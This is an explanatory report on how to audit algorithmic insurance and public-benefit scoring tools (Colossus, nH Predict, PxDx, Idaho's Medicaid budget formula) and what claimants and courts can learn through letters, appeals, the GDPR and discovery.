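Average payments are a poor basis for comparing groups, because people with cheaper cars correctly receive less for them. The auditor has to compare similar losses. But if the software wrongly flags more Black customers for fraud, comparing flagged claims only with other flagged claims will hide the problem. Having reviewers value the claims blind avoids this. If they value both groups' claims at $10,000 on average, and one group received an average of $9,800 and the other $9,300, both were underpaid, the second by $500 more.

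In its recent study of skilled nursing, HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Residents may have different medical needs, so the gap doesn't prove that the denials were wrong or that software caused them. OIG recommended that CMS find out why the rates differ.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a public-benefits score whose formula is known. The score flags students who might be receiving a college grant improperly. The formula adds two risk factors, based on the student's age and distance from their parents, and multiplies the sum by a factor for the type of education. A student whose first two factors add up to 70 scores 70 in higher professional education, which counts as high risk. The same student would score 84 in the lowest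 levels of vocational education, where the multiplier is 1.2, and count as very high risk. If some ethnic groups are more common in vocational education, the formula will give them higher scores without using ethnicity. The auditors used an unsupervised tool, which searches for groups with unusual results without the auditors specifying in advance which groups to compare.

Insurers often don't record race, but an auditor can estimate it from surnames and neighborhoods. Errors in these estimates usually make the measured gap in payouts smaller than the real one. Suppose Black claimants receive $1,000 less than white claimants for the same loss. If 80% of those the method labels Black are Black, and 90% of those it labels white are white, the measured gap is only $700. The measured gap can also be too large. The method identifies Black people most easily in mostly Black neighborhoods, so if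 the insurer underpays everyone there, the Black customers it identifies will have been underpaid by more than those elsewhere. An auditor should use these estimates only to compare groups, and check them against a sample of people who state their own race.

Outsiders have little published data for testing whether a score underpays. Healthcare Dive reports that health insurers have to publish only percentages for prior authorization, not the number of requests, so a reader can't tell whether a 10% denial rate represents 10 requests or 100,000. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* shows that marketplace insurers gave "Other" as the reason for 36% of their in-network denials and do not report which types of services they denied.

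### Overrides and deference

Blind review can also show what a low override rate means. Suppose staff override 20 of 1,000 scores. If those were the only wrong scores and staff corrected them, the software is accurate and the oversight works. But if 200 scores were wrong, staff left at least 180 uncorrected. The override rate is 2% in both cases, so reviewers have to check the claims that staff didn't override.

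Pressure from managers can also lower the override rate. If naviHealth punished staff for departing from the forecast, which UnitedHealth Group denies, few overrides there would suggest that staff were obeying managers.

The best evidence on how people respond to scores comes from child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused the software to show workers some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers overrode the software's recommendation in many of these cases. This is encouraging, but the errors were often mild and were not randomly assigned to workers.

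*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, compared workers who could see a risk score with workers who could not. It measured later harm to children whom the workers had decided not to investigate. Among those with a high score of 20, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Workers who saw the score still left some high-scoring children uninvestigated, and making them follow it more closely would have brought no significant benefit. They seem to have used the score while noticing things it missed.

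We can't assume that insurance reviewers would do the same. Unlike a child protection worker, an insurance reviewer who disagrees with a score may cost her employer a $14,000 nursing stay, and a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a file can't notice much. The nearest evidence from an insurer is that denials rose when UnitedHealthcare tested its approval model. The rise could reflect deference to the model or, as the company believed, better reviews.

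No published experiment seems to have tested insurance reviewers in this way, but an insurer could run one during ordinary claims handling. It could hide the score on a random half of 2,000 injury claims and have blind reviewers value a sample from each half. Suppose adjusters pay $9,000 on average when they see the score and $9,600 when they don't. If the blind valuations average $9,600, the score is causing an underpayment of $600 per claim. If they average $9,000, adjusters overpay without the score, and using it corrects the error.

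## What can a claimant or a court find out?

An insurer can run these tests on its own records, but a claimant usually has only a letter from the insurer. The driver with the neck injury might read that she has a soft-tissue injury with no lasting symptoms, without learning that a program valued her pain and suffering or that her injury code came from an incomplete summary.

### Letters, files and appeals

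US insurance rules vary by state and type of insurance, and no single rule requires every insurer to tell claimants about a score. A duty to give reasons doesn't necessarily reveal the score, because an insurer could give "soft-tissue injury" as its reason. Allstate agreed to give injury claimants a notice about Colossus, but the notice doesn't include the score.

The claim file may contain the score, as it did in naviHealth's records on Walter, the nursing facility patient. But the file may not show how the program calculated the score or how hard managers pushed staff to follow it. The driver may have to sue to see her file, because she is not the insurer's customer.

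Internal appeals and external reviews are better at correcting a decision than at explaining it. When Nick van Terheyden challenged Cigna's refusal to pay for his blood test, the independent reviewer had to decide whether he needed the test, which didn't require anyone to explain Cigna's PxDx system. He won, but nobody could learn anything about other patients' claims from the result.

### Idaho's budget tool

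People covered by a public scheme have a stronger right to an explanation. The US Constitution requires the government to follow fair procedures, known as due process, before it reduces a benefit someone is entitled to. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit over Medicaid in Idaho, shows how much a court can uncover in a due process case.

Idaho pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and software uses them to calculate a budget. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman whose budget calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

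When Idaho cut people's budgets in 2011, it called the reasons trade secrets and refused to disclose the formula, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents the participants, who sued in January 2012. They won an injunction that restored their earlier budgets and gave them access to the documents behind the calculation.

The court rejected three proposed versions of the letter announcing a cut. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes Judge B. Lynn Winmill's objection that one version did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". A letter that says only that several factors may have lowered the budget gives a participant nothing to dispute. He needs to know, for example, that the assessor now thinks he can dress himself, so that his family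 can explain that he can't.

Access to the data revealed problems that would not have appeared in any letter. The state started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Others had impossible amounts, such as a budget of $24 million, or identification numbers that matched nobody. The state built the formula from 733 records, about a fifth of the original set.

State employees estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but Winmill pointed out that hundreds of people could still have too little. 62% of budgets rose after a form of human review that the state later abolished. That figure, like a reversal rate on appeal, may overstate the error rate for everyone, but it was a clear reason to test the tool. The state had never checked how many budgets were too low.

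Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the tool violated due process because it was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily. He also objected to the secrecy of the assessor's scoring booklet. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, yet participants could not copy their answers or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared financial losses and said people might learn to give the answers that scored best. Winmill thought the state could largely address these concerns by disclosing only the relevant pages under a court order restricting their use.

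Disclosure alone would not have helped every participant. The state gave no reasons when it rejected an appeal at the first stage, and it had never defined the "health and safety" standard that participants had to meet. Also, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. Winmill therefore ordered the state to find each participant a suitable helper before confirming a cut.

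The case is a weaker precedent for private insurance, because due process limits what the government can do. But it shows that a court can understand a scoring formula well enough to find it unreliable, even when the experts disagree about how to fix it.

The participants have waited much longer for a replacement. The parties settled, and The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* says that participants gained the right to copy the completed scoring book. Idaho then chose a new assessment, but the publisher refused to let participants see the assessment's manual. A magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout the process "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports. The publisher stopped working with the state, which had to start again.

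In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline (*Memorandum Decision & Order*). According to the ACLU's page, last updated in November 2025, Idaho still has no fair replacement. In the meantime, the settlement lets participants keep their earlier budgets if those were higher. Idaho could have avoided part of the delay if, before choosing the vendor, it had secured the right to disclose the manual. Insurers that buy scoring software could secure the same right before they choose a vendor.

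### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, private companies also have to explain some automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR covers significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company that makes such decisions must tell the person affected that it does so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets the person request this information.

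The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

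The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how. The company can't refuse on the grounds that the calculation is complicated, but it also can't just send her the formula, since few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

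This kind of explanation could reveal a criterion that nobody specified. The homeowner whose kitchen flooded 19 days after she renewed her policy had a claim affected by the renewal date, which nobody had named as a criterion. Her insurer could change that date, run the claim again and tell her that the recommendation would have been $14,000 instead of $11,900. But somebody would have to think of changing the date. An explanation that varied only the contractor's estimate would be accurate but wouldn't show her that the date had lowered the recommendation.

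If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also found that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A vendor can therefore keep some details from a claimant, but it can't decide alone which ones.

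The right has a large gap for insurance claims, because the insurer may not have to explain the software's logic if an adjuster genuinely makes the decision. The claimant can still ask for a copy of her personal data. That probably includes her score, since the court treated CK's credit profile as data CK could obtain under the general right of access.

Enforcing the right can also take years. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation or a proper reason for withholding it. The EU ruling came more than five years later, and the case then went back to a court in Vienna.

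### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

A US court can order a company to produce evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant information. In the case over nH Predict, UnitedHealth asked the court to limit discovery at first to the named plaintiffs. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that the court refused in September 2025, partly because splitting discovery would cause delay.

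The plaintiffs then asked for much more, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted part of their request in its *Order* of March 9 (2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Design of nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals, expected benefits and use, and its developers' names | The underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
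| Policies and training | Material on skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Material on rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and any projected savings on them | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of people who recommend post-acute care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
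| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | |
| Notices ending coverage | Names and contact details of staff involved in 300 patients' cases | The same details for the whole proposed class |

These documents could show whether clinicians made the decisions, which is the main question in the contract claims. If they show that UnitedHealth expected shorter stays to save a certain amount, and that coordinators received worse evaluations when patients stayed past the forecast, a jury could conclude that the forecast had largely replaced clinical judgment. Documents showing that coordinators regularly departed from the forecast without consequences would support UnitedHealth.

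The order covers only the names and contact details of staff involved in the 300 cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers can use these to find the staff and ask what they did, but the details don't show how many of the 300 denials were wrong. The order also doesn't specify how to choose the cases, so they may not represent the whole class.

Without the rules and data, the plaintiffs can't rerun a case to see whether being married shortens the forecast. They may learn something indirectly, because UnitedHealth had to produce all documents that analyze or discuss nH Predict, and these could include tests of its accuracy.

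The court denied the plaintiffs the source code because its relevance to the contract claims was doubtful, not because of trade secrecy. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), written by two lawyers, similarly links the scope of discovery to the plaintiffs' focus on contractual promises. A claim that the program discriminated, or that UnitedHealth used it unreasonably, would give plaintiffs a better argument for seeing how it works. Federal law had already blocked the plaintiffs' claim of insurance bad faith.

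Policyholders with other kinds of insurance may be able to find out more. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* summarizes advice from lawyers at Cohen Ziffer, who suggest asking for an AI system's training data because an insurer's use of software that optimizes payouts may support a bad faith claim. If the homeowner's insurer had to produce the past settlements behind its recommendation, her lawyer could discover the effect of the renewal date.

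According to the order, a sworn statement for UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. If that is correct, nH Predict can't explain naviHealth's high denial rates for those facilities.

UnitedHealth also said that it began using nH Predict on July 1, 2019. The Senate subcommittee dated the transfer of post-acute care to naviHealth to 2021, which made the 2020 rise in skilled nursing denials seem to predate the software. UnitedHealth's date makes that less certain, although it doesn't show how widely the company used the program in 2020.

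### After the March order

UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply. It said it needed longer because the records were numerous and complex and covered nearly a decade, and the court gave it until April 29 to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) then extended the deadline to May 6 for some items and to May 20 for the disciplinary records.

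The next dispute was about damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs said that members overpaid for their plans because UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of the claims review it had promised. They wanted the company's bids to Medicare, which contain the figures behind its premiums. UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that it had raised this defense too late.

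On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add the defense, without deciding whether it would succeed. The choice of damages affects how much the case can reveal. If members recover the part of their premiums that paid for a missing service, the court may never have to decide whether any particular denial was wrong. The plaintiffs have also proposed damages for the breach of their coverage terms, which could require the court to examine the denials more closely.

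The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification and required the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The September ruling reopened parts of that schedule. Even the original trial-ready date was four years after the lawsuit began, a long wait for people who needed nursing care in 2023. In July 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to replace one of them, William Hull, with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026).

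### A proposed class of 3 million Cigna members

The plaintiffs in a California lawsuit over Cigna's automated denials asked the court on October 30, 2026, to certify a class of 3 million people. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case (Hoff, 2026). Cigna does not seem to have responded publicly to the motion, though it has long disputed the accusations about PxDx.

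The plaintiffs are probably right, since few people would sue alone over a bill as small as van Terheyden's. But if the court had to spend ten minutes deciding whether each member's treatment was necessary, it would need 500,000 hours. A claim that Cigna's doctors signed denials without reading the files would suit a class much better, because the same evidence about the process could apply to everyone.

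The plaintiffs also need a reliable way to identify the class members. In March 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to certify a class of patients who said UMR, a claims administrator owned by UnitedHealth, had failed to fully cover care to prevent HIV. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that their expert had used claims data to infer why patients had certain tests, and that the judge found this insufficiently rigorous. The Cigna plaintiffs should be able to identify class members more easily if the company's records show which denials went through PxDx.

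A refusal can greatly reduce the pressure on an insurer, because it has much less to lose against two people than against thousands. *UnitedHealthcare Unit Settles PrEP Coverage Fight* (Caulder, 2026) reports that two customers agreed in May to settle with a UnitedHealthcare subsidiary over the same kind of HIV care.

### Lawsuits as audits

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that a regulator's questionnaire might not. Lawyers can question a former coordinator under oath, compare her answers with her performance reviews and ask a judge to order more documents. The Hensley case, for example, produced much of the public evidence on Colossus.

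The evidence a court can see depends on which legal claims survive, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs found when they asked for the source code. The court can also restrict who sees the documents, so lawyers may learn exactly how a score works but be unable to tell other claimants.

A settlement may compensate patients, but it often doesn't establish how many denials were wrong. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) mentions a separate case in which UnitedHealth agreed to pay $20.25 million over allegedly improper denials. The company said the case concerned processes it no longer used.

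A lawsuit can discourage an audit. A manager of Idaho's program testified that the state had always intended to test its budget tool regularly, but lawyers advised it not to test or improve the tool during the case. A company may also fear that a test showing underpayment will become evidence against it. While testing is stopped, the tool still sets people's budgets or payments.

Plaintiffs can also ask for more than money in a settlement. Idaho, for example, agreed in its settlement to let anyone inspect and copy its budget-setting methods, models and tools. Patients suing a private insurer could ask for independent doctors to review a random sample of denials and publish the results. The insurer would have to agree, but a court would not first have to rule that the software's logic was relevant to a breach of contract.
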